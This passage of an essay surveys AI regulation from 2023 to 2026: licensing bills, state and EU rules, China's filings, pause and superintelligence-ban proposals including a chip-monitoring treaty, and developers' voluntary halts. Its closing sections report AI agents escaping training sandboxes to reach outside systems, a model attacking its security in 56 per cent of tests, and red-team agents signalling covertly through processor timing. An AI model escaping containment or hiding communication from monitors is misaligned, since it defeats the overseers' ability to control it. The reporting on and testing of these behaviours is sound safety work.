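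The companies' later behaviour is some evidence against the suspicion that they wanted licences mainly to keep rivals out. OpenAI opposed a California safety bill in 2024, and when Altman returned to the Senate in May 2025, he asked for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down" (Fortune, 2025). A company that expected licences to protect it from rivals would have had reason to keep asking for them. But Altman's change of tone is also a reason not to rely on industry support, which may last only while a strict law seems likely or the public is worried.

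Licences are harder to enforce for open models. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), anyone can copy them, remove the safeguards and run the model privately. A regulator who later withdraws the licence cannot get the copies back. Microsoft noted that moving weights from one country to another was already trivial. Licensing would therefore be strictest for open models, and it might stop developers from releasing the most capable ones.

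Altman proposed exempting less capable models from licensing. This protects most open-source developers at first, but the exemption works less well as efficiency gains make smaller models more capable. A regulator then has to either require licences for these models, which the exemption was meant to avoid, or leave some dangerous models unlicensed. Restricting open models would also considerably hinder independent researchers, who use them to study how AI fails.

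Regulators also lacked expertise. When Senator Kennedy asked Altman whether he would be qualified to administer the rules he had proposed, Altman said, "I love my current job", and offered to recommend other people. Staff hired from the companies understand the models but may be reluctant to offend former colleagues. Without them, an agency may have to accept whatever the companies tell it.

Anderljung and colleagues wanted governments to spend more on attracting experts and developing tests before they imposed strict rules. Oversight has since become harder. Nat Purser, whose institute supports compulsory audits of leading developers, told the Associated Press in December 2026 that more powerful models are more difficult to oversee, partly because it is harder to understand why they do what they do. That is a good reason to doubt that an official could certify a model as safe, but it is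 also a reason to doubt the developer's own assurance, which is the alternative if nobody else checks.

### From a reporting order to state laws

The first national rule in the United States required companies to report to the government but not to get its permission. President Joe Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 told companies training models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP to report their plans, their security measures and the results of their safety tests. A company that reported a worrying test result could still release the model. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10²³ FLOP, a thousand times lower, which was sensible because a fairly small model might be dangerous if it specialised in designing viruses.

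Presidents can issue and revoke executive orders without a vote in Congress, and President Donald Trump revoked this one on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule requiring regular reports but had not finalized it.

California's legislature tried to go further with SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ FLOP and cost over $100 million to train. Before training, a developer would have needed a written safety plan and a way to shut the model down completely. The bill would have forbidden the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass deaths or $500 million of damage from an attack on infrastructure. It would also have required yearly outside audits and, much as Microsoft had proposed, made large data centres identify their customers.

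Under SB 1047, the developer would have judged the risk itself, and the state attorney general could have sued if it judged badly, so the bill did not create a licence. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was being used in a high-risk setting. The first objection is a fair criticism of a compute threshold, but it is a reason to add other criteria rather than to veto the bill, since the veto left both small and large models free of its rules.

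A year later Newsom signed a milder bill by Wiener, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP and puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and publish a report when they release a new model. Developers must tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The law protects employees who report dangers and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. Unlike SB 1047, it does not forbid the release of a dangerous model.

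New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators amend it. The amended law drops the ban and resembles California's. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Large developers must also register with the state, but registration only identifies the company and involves no judgment of whether its model is safe.

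Illinois added annual audits in SB 315. An audit can reveal that a company is ignoring its safety plan, which publishing the plan alone cannot do. An audit requirement amounts to a licence only if the company must pass the audit before it can release the model.

In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that his administration considered burdensome, arguing that companies should not have to follow different rules in every state.

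### Europe's power to withdraw a model

The European Union's AI Act took effect in stages from August 2024. It presumes that a general-purpose model has "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure or learning that it will. It must also test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025.

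The Act also addresses some weaknesses of a fixed threshold. The Commission can change the threshold, and it can designate a model below it as having systemic risk if the model's abilities or number of users justify this. A developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that the model does not pose systemic risk. Open-source models are exempt from some paperwork unless they pose systemic risk.

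On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce these rules. It can demand documents, run its own tests on a model and fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require the developer to restrict a model, withdraw it from the market or recall it.

The last of these powers achieves much of what Altman meant by taking a licence away. But a developer does not need approval before releasing a model, so millions of people may start using it while the Commission is still reading the documents. This matters less for a model that runs on the company's servers, because the company can switch it off. If the weights have been published, a recall comes too late because it cannot remove the copies people have already downloaded.

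### China's filings

China comes closest to licensing. Its rules on generative AI, meaning AI that produces text, images and other content, took effect on 15 August 2023, a month before Blumenthal and Hawley published their framework. A company that offers the public a service that could influence opinion must pass a security assessment and file details with the authorities. This is officially a filing, not a licence, but in practice companies wait for the regulator to accept it before they open a chatbot to the public. The regulator had accepted filings for 302 services by the end of 2024.

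The rules have no compute threshold, so they apply to small models as well as large ones, but they exempt research and internal use. A technical standard from 2024 describes the tests. A company draws at least 1,000 questions from a prepared bank, and at least 90 per cent of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of a separate set of questions that it should not answer. The standard lists 31 kinds of risk, including discrimination, breaches of privacy and content that challenges the political system.

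Such a test is a poor guide to catastrophic risk, though it can measure how often a chatbot offends the censors. A model that gave unacceptable answers to 100 of 1,000 questions would pass, even if one of those answers were a workable recipe for a pandemic virus.

China's government has reviewed hundreds of AI services before release while its companies continued to build competitive models. This weakens the objection of Hirono, who could not imagine a licensing scheme broad enough for the technology. But Chinese officials check mainly for content they have already decided to forbid, while an American or European agency would have to look for abilities that even the developer might not know about. China's record also shows how a government can use a licence to control what people read, and Anderljung and colleagues had warned that officials might abuse such power.

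### The return of licensing in Washington

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a bill in September 2025 that was narrower and stricter than their framework. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) reported that developers of models above 10²⁶ FLOP would have to take part in a federal evaluation programme. A developer that released a model without taking part would pay $1 million for every day of operation. That is under 2 per cent of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion a year, or about $55 million a day, so a large developer could choose to pay the fine.

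Support for binding rules had grown by September 2026, after a summer in which AI agents broke into other companies' systems. That month OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, 16 months after Altman had asked senators not to slow the industry down. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators wanted to give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the government block unsafe models. Their draft would also override state AI laws. A milder House bill by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would require independent audits and public reports from large developers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

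A company that needs a licence has to wait until the government grants one. If the government only has the power to block a model, the company can go ahead unless the government acts, so an understaffed agency may miss a model it should have stopped.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, sent Congress a draft bill that would give the government an especially narrow power to block AI models. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the government could act only against a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control. The Commerce Department would also have to persuade a federal judge in Washington to stop the model, and no other federal agency could suspend it.

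A judge would be a useful check on officials who wanted to punish a company for political reasons. But the government would have to prove a danger that nobody had yet seen, with evidence that mostly belonged to the developer. Anthropic's bill partly addresses this by requiring outside evaluators to report an imminent risk within 72 hours. If it was unclear whether a model was safe, the bill would usually allow its release, whereas an FDA-style licence would delay it until the developer showed that the model was safe enough.

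On 1 October 2026, Representative Pramila Jayapal released a framework that would require every AI company to have a public charter, somewhat like a national bank's. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), Congress would approve charters for companies worth $1 billion or more, and a new authority would approve them for smaller companies. Companies would have to renew their charters every ten years, and high-risk systems would have to pass tests in isolated government facilities before release.

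Jayapal also wanted to put union and public-interest representatives on company boards and to bar companies from owning both AI systems and the infrastructure they run on. Microsoft, which had asked for both to be licensed in 2023, would have to give up one. Many of these conditions concern economic power and would do little to make a model safer. The framework also does not define "AI company", so a small firm that adds a chatbot to its website cannot tell whether it would need a charter. If Congress voted on each large company, approval could depend more on lobbying than on test results.

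No federal licence for advanced AI existed by early December 2026. Democrats had won both houses of Congress in November, and Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), expected them to press for rules on the most advanced models, with some Republican support. The Associated Press reported in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) that Trump still preferred "self-policing" and had signed a voluntary accord with the companies.

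*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts the new Democratic majorities at 259 or more seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. If Trump vetoed a licensing bill, its supporters would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate, even if every Democrat voted to override.

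## Calls to pause AI or ban superintelligence, 2023 to 2026

Since March 2023, some people have asked developers to stop building more powerful AI models for six months, for decades or permanently, whereas licensing would let companies with permission continue. The calls to stop range from a one-sentence statement to a draft treaty with 15 articles.

### The six-month pause

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the open letter that Kurzweil declined to sign, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Developers and independent experts would use the pause to write shared safety rules, which outsiders would audit.

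Fortune (2023) reported more than 1,100 signatories in the first days, including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* announced that Bengio, the institute's founder and a pioneer of modern AI, had also signed. By August 2026 the letter had 31,810 signatures.

The letter's signatories clearly answered two of the six questions by saying that the pause should bind every laboratory and start at once. They also wanted it to be "public and verifiable" but did not explain how anyone would check it. The signatories wanted governments to enforce a pause by imposing a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree to one quickly.

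The letter was least clear about what it covered, as Kurzweil complained. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) restated "more powerful than GPT-4" as "larger than GPT-4", which is a different test because a larger model can be less capable. OpenAI had not published GPT-4's size or how much computation was used to train it, so a rival could not have applied either test with confidence.

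The letter was also ambiguous about when the pause would end. A company might have thought it could resume after six months, but the letter also said that developers should build powerful systems only once they were confident that the effects would be positive and the risks manageable. A company that followed this condition might have had to wait years.

No major developer paused in response. Sam Altman said in April 2023 that OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5, but he did not present this as a concession to the letter, which he thought lacked technical detail. Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, in July, before the proposed six-month pause would have ended. No government imposed the moratorium either. President Biden's executive order that October required developers to submit reports but let them continue their work.

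The biologists' moratorium of 1974 worked without enforcement and, like the AI pause proposed in 2023, concerned only a few groups. But the biologists were asking their own field to put off specific experiments until a meeting seven months later. Most signatories of the 2023 proposal were outsiders asking commercial rivals to stop work on their main product.

### Yudkowsky's demand for a shutdown

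Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, refrained from signing the letter because he thought it asked for too little. He responded in *TIME* magazine with *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*. He expected everyone on Earth to die if anyone built a superhuman AI under the conditions at the time.

Yudkowsky wanted an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exception for governments or militaries. Futurism quoted his demand to shut down "all the large GPU clusters", the groups of specialised chips that companies use to train their most powerful models. He also wanted governments to track every chip sold and to cap the computation anyone could use to train a model, lowering the cap as algorithms became more efficient. If a country outside the agreement built a forbidden data centre, he thought the signatories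 should be willing to destroy it by airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear war.

This short article answered more of the six questions than the open letter had. It set no number for the ceiling and no condition for ending the halt, though Yudkowsky suggested that making superhuman AI safe might take 30 years or more.

Yudkowsky's readiness to use force attracted the most criticism. He proposed military action by governments under an agreement, much as Bostrom had in 2002 for assemblers, not attacks by private people. Whether that is reasonable depends heavily on the size of the danger. Suppose an air strike on a data centre carries a 10 per cent chance of a nuclear war that kills a quarter of humanity. The expected loss is 2.5 per cent of humanity, so the strike is worthwhile only if it reduces the chance that the data centre kills everyone by more than 2.5 percentage points. Yudkowsky thought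 that outcome was almost certain without a strike. But the government that owned the data centre would presumably think it much less likely, or it would not have built the centre, and so might well retaliate.

A reporter raised the article at a White House press briefing soon afterwards, but the government did not adopt any of it.

### A prohibition with two conditions

The Future of Life Institute tried again in October 2025 with a one-sentence call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely and control it, and "strong public buy-in". The institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks.

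Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also named Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, among the signatories. The Center for AI Safety counted five Nobel laureates among them and called the group the broadest ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. More than 134,000 people had signed by August 2026.

The statement left out verification, enforcement and any way to tell when a developer was getting too close to superintelligence. A company could have signed it and kept training larger models on the grounds that none of them was superintelligent yet. The omissions probably helped to attract signatures, since people with politics as different as Bannon's and Prince Harry's might not have agreed on details such as which government agency should inspect data centres.

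Its two conditions for lifting the ban, scientific consensus on safety and public buy-in, are an improvement on the 2023 letter, but someone would have to decide whether they had been met. If 70 per cent of AI researchers thought superintelligence would be safe, the other 30 per cent could reasonably deny that there was a consensus. "Public buy-in" might mean a vote in one country or opinion polls in a hundred. Scientists would also have to agree about the safety of a system nobody was allowed to build, relying on theory and tests of weaker models.

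### A draft treaty built around chips

A month later, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), who work at Yudkowsky's institute, described one form such a prohibition could take in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The United States and China would lead the agreement and try to bring in every other country, and a technical body would run it from day to day. They admit that governments do not yet have the will to sign it.

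The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can safely test for that, so the working rules count the computation used in training instead:

- **Above 10²⁴ FLOP:** nobody may train a model.
- **Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP:** the developer must show inspectors all the code and data and use only approved techniques. Training can start only after American and Chinese inspectors at the site have both agreed in writing.
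- **Below 10²² FLOP:** the developer needs no permission.

A lower cap of 10²³ FLOP would apply to further training of existing models. People could keep using those models, including the 50 to 100 that had exceeded the main cap by mid-2025. The technical body could make exceptions for uses it considered safe, such as self-driving cars and medicine.

The main cap is 10²⁴ FLOP, a hundredth of the level at which California's rules begin, and it is low even by the standards of 2025. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so nobody could train a similar model under the cap. A model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens of text would take 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP and could be trained with approval.

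Inspectors need to know where the chips are to enforce a cap on computation. The draft measures chips using Nvidia's H100 AI chip as the unit. If a company owns 5,000 H100s, its government must register their location and serial numbers within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, and update the register every 90 days. The company keeps the chips and the building. A firm with 24 H100s in an office might have to move them to a larger centre and use them remotely.

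Inspectors then check what the chips are doing. They can install cameras, measure the electricity the chips draw, and rerun samples of the declared work to see whether the results match. They can also limit the speed of the cables between chips. Training requires chips to exchange data much faster than running a finished model does, so slow cables would let a company run a chatbot but not train a new one. If inspectors cannot tell what the chips are doing, the company must switch them off.

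Under the plan, anyone moving chips would have to give 14 days' notice, and a broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors certified that it had been destroyed. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory. Such tracking is feasible because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors for AI, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print their finest patterns. Gwern Branwen's idea of regulating a few chip factories, which Sotala and Yampolskiy had dismissed in 2015 along with other forms of relinquishment, became a central part of the plan.

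### How far a hidden cluster could get

Nobody would have to register a cluster of 16 or fewer H100 chips. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a training run might use 40 per cent of that, so 16 would do about 6.4 × 10¹⁵ useful operations a second. At that rate, they would take about five years to reach the cap of 10²⁴ FLOP.

Scher and colleagues calculate two years because they assume the chips use less precise numbers, which doubles their speed, and run at 50 per cent of capacity. On either estimate, breaking the cap with one small unregistered cluster would be slow. But the same 16 chips could pass 10²² FLOP in 18 days even at the slower speed, so their owner could easily do a medium-sized training run without the required approval.

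Larger hidden clusters would be much faster. The last column gives Scher and colleagues' judgement of how hard each would be to find.

| Hidden H100s | Time to reach 10²² FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Difficulty of finding them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years | Likely to be challenging |
| 100 | 3 days | 9½ months | May be quite difficult just below this size |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | Unclear |
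| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 3 days | Probably fairly easy |

At 2025 prices, 100 chips cost about $3 million, which many companies could afford. A cluster of that size could exceed the cap in less than a year, and inspectors might well miss it.

That first violation would do little harm by itself, because a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP would be weaker than many already in use. 1,000 hidden chips would need almost eight years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. The treaty therefore has a good chance of catching anyone who tries to surpass the leading models of 2025 by using more computation.

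It is less likely to succeed against anyone who needs less computation. Scher and colleagues estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of performance to a third each year. At that rate, a model that once took 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 1.2 × 10²⁴ after four years, and 100 hidden chips could train it in a year.

### Limits on research

For this reason the draft also restricts research into better ways to train general-purpose AI, ways to train one model across scattered clusters, and more efficient AI chips. Officials would classify each line of work as controlled or prohibited. They would monitor controlled research, and nobody could fund, publish or teach prohibited research. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, could continue.

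Inspectors would interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is manageable because the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff. Whistleblowers and their families could get asylum abroad.

The proposal resembles Joy's wish to limit the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge, but it specifies which knowledge to limit and which officials would decide. It still faces the problem, described by Drexler in 1986, of drawing a line between permitted and restricted research. A mathematician who finds a faster way to train a program that reads X-rays may also have found a faster way to train a chatbot. Reynolds's First Amendment objection would also apply in the United States.

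Scher and colleagues agree that restricting research is "normally a bad idea" and concede that a few people with ordinary computers might secretly develop a new kind of AI. But the ban could be useful even if some people evaded it. If it slowed progress in algorithms from a factor of 3 to 1.3 a year, a hundredfold improvement would take almost 18 years instead of four.

The draft's focus on training is now out of date. It concentrates on training because the models of August 2025 did not seem able to contribute much to AI research themselves. By the end of November 2026, Anthropic was promising to wait 14 days before using a new model in research on its successors, as Phillips (2026) reported in *Call Me A Radical*. If existing models can do the forbidden research, inspectors must monitor what people use models for as well as which models they train. Scher and colleagues had warned that such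 controls would be more invasive than controls on training.

### Enforcement and the veto

Under the draft, a country that suspects another of cheating can request a challenge inspection. The accused country must open the site within 24 hours and must accept up to 20 of these inspections a year.

However, the treaty's executive council must approve each inspection unanimously, and at first its only members would be the United States and China. Either could therefore block an inspection of its own territory. Baruch had proposed removing the veto in 1946, but the Soviet Union refused to give it up. The treaty's veto makes the two powers more likely to sign, but it also makes the treaty harder to enforce against them. Each could still monitor the other with satellites and spies, and refusing an inspection would strongly suggest a violation.

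If a country breaks the rules, the others begin with diplomacy, sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, they may sabotage its computers, seize its chips or bomb its data centres, even if it never joined the treaty. They must explain publicly what they are attacking and what would make them stop. Members also promise not to retaliate for a justified attack, but a government might not keep that promise if its own territory were bombed.

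The proposed treaty has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions once researchers have had years of success with alignment (making an AI reliably pursue the goals its designers intend), experts agree that the methods work, and strong controls on misuse are in place. They think this could take decades. A member can leave with 12 months' notice, but must first give up its large clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. A determined government might not comply. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions.

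### Rivals, defences and lost benefits

The most common objection to a pause is that rivals would not stop. Scher and colleagues largely accept this as an argument against pausing alone. They estimate that an American pause might last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pact between only the United States and China might give the world a couple of years.

Some developers claim they would stop if everyone did. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, said he would support a pause if other companies and countries joined, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, a release from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office. In February Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down on similar terms. Such promises are easy to make while nobody expects the condition to be met. But if the speakers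 meant them, they lacked a reliable way to check on each other, which registered chips would partly provide.

Drexler doubted that inspectors could ever find forbidden AI research. His doubt still holds for finished models, but verifying training is more feasible than he expected, as long as it requires this much hardware.

Kurzweil's alternative to a broad ban was to build defences. Scher and colleagues reply that attackers may be ready before defenders, and that some weapons may be too difficult to defend against. They mention "advanced nanotechnology" as something a superintelligence might create, a possibility that has become a reason to delay AI. In 2002, by contrast, Bostrom wanted superintelligence to arrive early so that it could protect people from nanotechnology.

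Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a halt would also sacrifice benefits, but they think it is worthwhile because many experts put the chance that AI causes human extinction at around 10 per cent. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38 per cent of AI researchers put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10 per cent or more, and the rest put it lower. A chance of 1 per cent would still be alarming, but it would justify a shorter or milder halt.

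Critics might also fear that governments would abuse a system that concentrates computing power and tracks scientists. The draft would intrude on far fewer people than Bostrom's "high-tech panopticon", because it would monitor chips and researchers instead of putting a camera on everyone. Scher and colleagues argue that the present course is more dangerous to freedom, since between one and ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. That is a good reply to people who expect developers to succeed in controlling one, but it is less reassuring to people who doubt that superintelligence is coming soon, because they would not see the monitoring as averting any danger.

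### Two bills in Congress

Senator Bernie Sanders brought the idea of a halt into American legislation in March 2026. His first bill would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI. Inspectors could easily check compliance, because data centres are large and use a great deal of electricity. But companies could continue training AI in the data centres they already had.

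That September Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause other advanced AI. The bill's definition of superintelligence changed within three weeks. The first summary from Sanders's office, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included any system that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. Chatbots already matched many people at a broad range of tasks, so a prosecutor could have argued that the ban covered products then on sale.

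The version that Sanders introduced on 23 September covers AI that exceeds human performance across most domains, or that could destroy or disempower humanity, according to the sponsors in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. This definition is narrower but still hard to apply, because a court would need a list of domains and would have to decide whether "human" means an average person or the best expert. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* raised a similar difficulty, that regulators would have to decide when improvements across many abilities had become unacceptable.

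The temporary pause has a clearer boundary. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, it would apply to systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. Developers could not train, modify or fine-tune such systems, or deploy any they had not yet released. Read literally, this would also prevent a company from retraining a released model to correct a dangerous fault.

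The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written the safety rules. After that, developers would need the department's approval to deploy advanced models. A president could therefore end the pause early by appointing officials to write weak rules quickly, or prolong it by leaving posts empty.

Unlike the open letters, the bill has severe penalties. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, people who recklessly break certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could lose their authorisation to operate and forfeit their assets. The bill would also direct the government to seek international agreements and use export controls, but until those worked, only the United States would be pausing, because American courts cannot imprison developers in China.

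Some employees of AI companies supported the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that people should not take that gamble, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The newspaper gave the bill little chance of passing in a Republican-controlled Congress.

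The Trump administration took a less restrictive approach. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* noted that in June Trump had created a voluntary process for developers to share models with the government before release. His administration also ruled out compulsory licences for new models.

Both versions of the superintelligence bill were still in committee in November. On 2 December Sanders called AI a "national emergency" on the Senate floor and again demanded a pause and a ban. He planned to revive the legislation when the new Congress met in January 2027.

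### What the public was asked

Sanders told the Senate that voters in every part of the country had responded well to candidates who opposed the advance of AI. Elections are a rough measure of opinion on AI because people vote on many issues at once. Pollsters ask about AI directly, but the answers depend on how the questions are worded.

In April 2023 the polling company YouGov told more than 20,000 American adults that over 1,000 technology leaders had signed the pause letter because they feared profound risks. It then asked whether they would support a six-month pause on "some kinds of AI development". About 69 per cent said yes and 13 per cent said no. The introduction probably raised support, because it gave the signatories' reason for a pause and no reason against one.

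The Future of Life Institute commissioned a poll of 2,000 American adults shortly before it published its 2025 statement. It reported that 64 per cent thought superhuman AI should never be developed, or should not be developed until it was proven safe and controllable. This figure combines people who wanted a permanent ban with people who would accept superintelligence if it met those conditions. The institute was campaigning for a prohibition at the time.

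In an article for *The Atlantic* in October 2026, Sanders wrote that 91 per cent of Americans thought AI needed safeguards and 73 per cent feared that it could threaten humanity's survival. The Ukrainian outlet Інше ТВ, in *Злиття з машинами вже триває* (2026), repeated these figures without giving the poll questions or sample sizes. Neither figure measures support for a ban, because a person who wants safeguards might prefer licensing. To find out how firm support for a ban is, a pollster would have to ask whether people would still want one if China refused to join, or if the ban delayed new medicines by ten years.

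## Voluntary halts by AI developers and calls to slow down together, 2023 to 2026

AI developers had promised to stop under certain conditions long before Sanders tried to force them to. In September 2023, six months after the Future of Life Institute's open letter, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of safety rules for its own models. OpenAI followed that December with its Preparedness Framework. Both companies described dangerous levels of ability and the safeguards each level would need. Each said it would hold back a model that reached a dangerous level until the safeguards were ready.

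### A promise to stop on a condition

OpenAI rates a model Critical for cybersecurity if, for example, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. Such a model could do damage before release if someone stole it or it attacked other systems by itself, so OpenAI needs strong safeguards during training too.

This kind of promise answers more of the six questions than the 2023 letter did. It covers the company's own models, takes effect at a measured level of ability, and ends when the safeguards are ready. But the company sets the thresholds, runs the tests, judges the results, and can change the policy.

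In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause training powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Anthropic argued that if one developer paused to put safety measures in place while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world might end up less safe. Under the updated policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

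Drexler had argued in 1986 that democracies needed a comfortable lead before they could be careful, and the new policy applies the same reasoning to companies. If the safeguards for a new model take four months to build, a company with a six-month lead can wait for them and still be first, but a company with a two-month lead would fall two months behind. The pledge is weakest when the race is close, which is also when developers are most tempted to neglect safety. Anthropic's reasoning is sound if a more careless company would take its place. But every developer can believe this about its rivals, and if they all do, none will stop.

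### OpenAI's August pause

The halts of 2026 followed incidents in which AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) got around the limits of their test or training environments and accessed outside computer systems without permission.

OpenAI described its first halt in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, a post of 18 August 2026. Immediately after an incident in July, the company stopped running its most advanced models on research computers where the models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It allowed some of this work to resume fairly quickly under tighter controls.

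OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, such as repairing a faulty program, and training software adjusts it to do more of whatever earned a high score. Fortune (2026) also reported that the largest run OpenAI had planned stayed on hold for longer, while smaller-scale training and evaluations continued. The pause did not affect models already on sale.

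The company had a second reason to slow down. On 7 August it decided that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. The 2023 policies were written for this situation, and OpenAI did delay parts of Astra's development and release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), posted on 1 September, concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level and that its safeguards were now good enough for release. OpenAI had restarted the large training run on 28 August, after putting new security requirements in place, but was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

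OpenAI wrote those requirements itself, decided when it had met them, and named no outside body that had to agree before training resumed. It published some of its evidence, including a test that gave models a very hard task and an opportunity to attack the surrounding security systems instead. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, attempted such an attack in 56 per cent of the tests when it ran without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. This is encouraging, but OpenAI based the test on an incident it already knew about, and a model that passes might still misbehave in a way nobody has thought to test.

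OpenAI estimated that one of the new safeguards, monitoring its models, added about 20 per cent to the computation needed to run them. A competitor that skipped the monitoring could do about 20 per cent more work on the same chips, so a careful company has some reason to want its rivals to follow the same rules.

Sam Altman presented the pause as keeping a promise, writing that OpenAI had always said it would act if capabilities were outstripping safety, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). A few days earlier, Anthropic had said that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. But on 31 August, Anthropic announced that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. A training environment is a simulated setting in which a model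 practises tasks, so a company can pause the riskiest ones and continue training in the rest.

### The wider pause in September

OpenAI's next halt was wider. After another incident on 20 September, it stopped the training run involved, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models and any use of them with tools. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) quotes two conditions for ending the pause. OpenAI had to confirm that it had closed the gap in its network controls, and it had to test its own systems for weaknesses with more attacks. OpenAI also gave up training the model involved in the incident.

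Stopping that run had taken longer than it should have. It did not stop automatically as expected, so staff were unsure whether it should stop at all. They shut it down by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. Under a rule OpenAI had described in August for its most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity if they could not rule out a real problem within 30 minutes.

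OpenAI resumed training on 1 October and announced this on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The company said the pause lasted 11 days, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. That figure counts from the day of the incident, but OpenAI decided on the wider pause afterwards, so most of the halted work may have stopped for less than 11 days.

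The company used the time to test its own defences with teams of AI agents. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, escaped from their restricted environments and reached the live internet. The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet* describes an experiment in which agents in separate environments, with no network connection or shared files, passed information to each other through tiny differences in how fast a processor fetched data. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses it found and decided to train its most advanced models without internet access. The models now practise browsing on a stored copy of the web.

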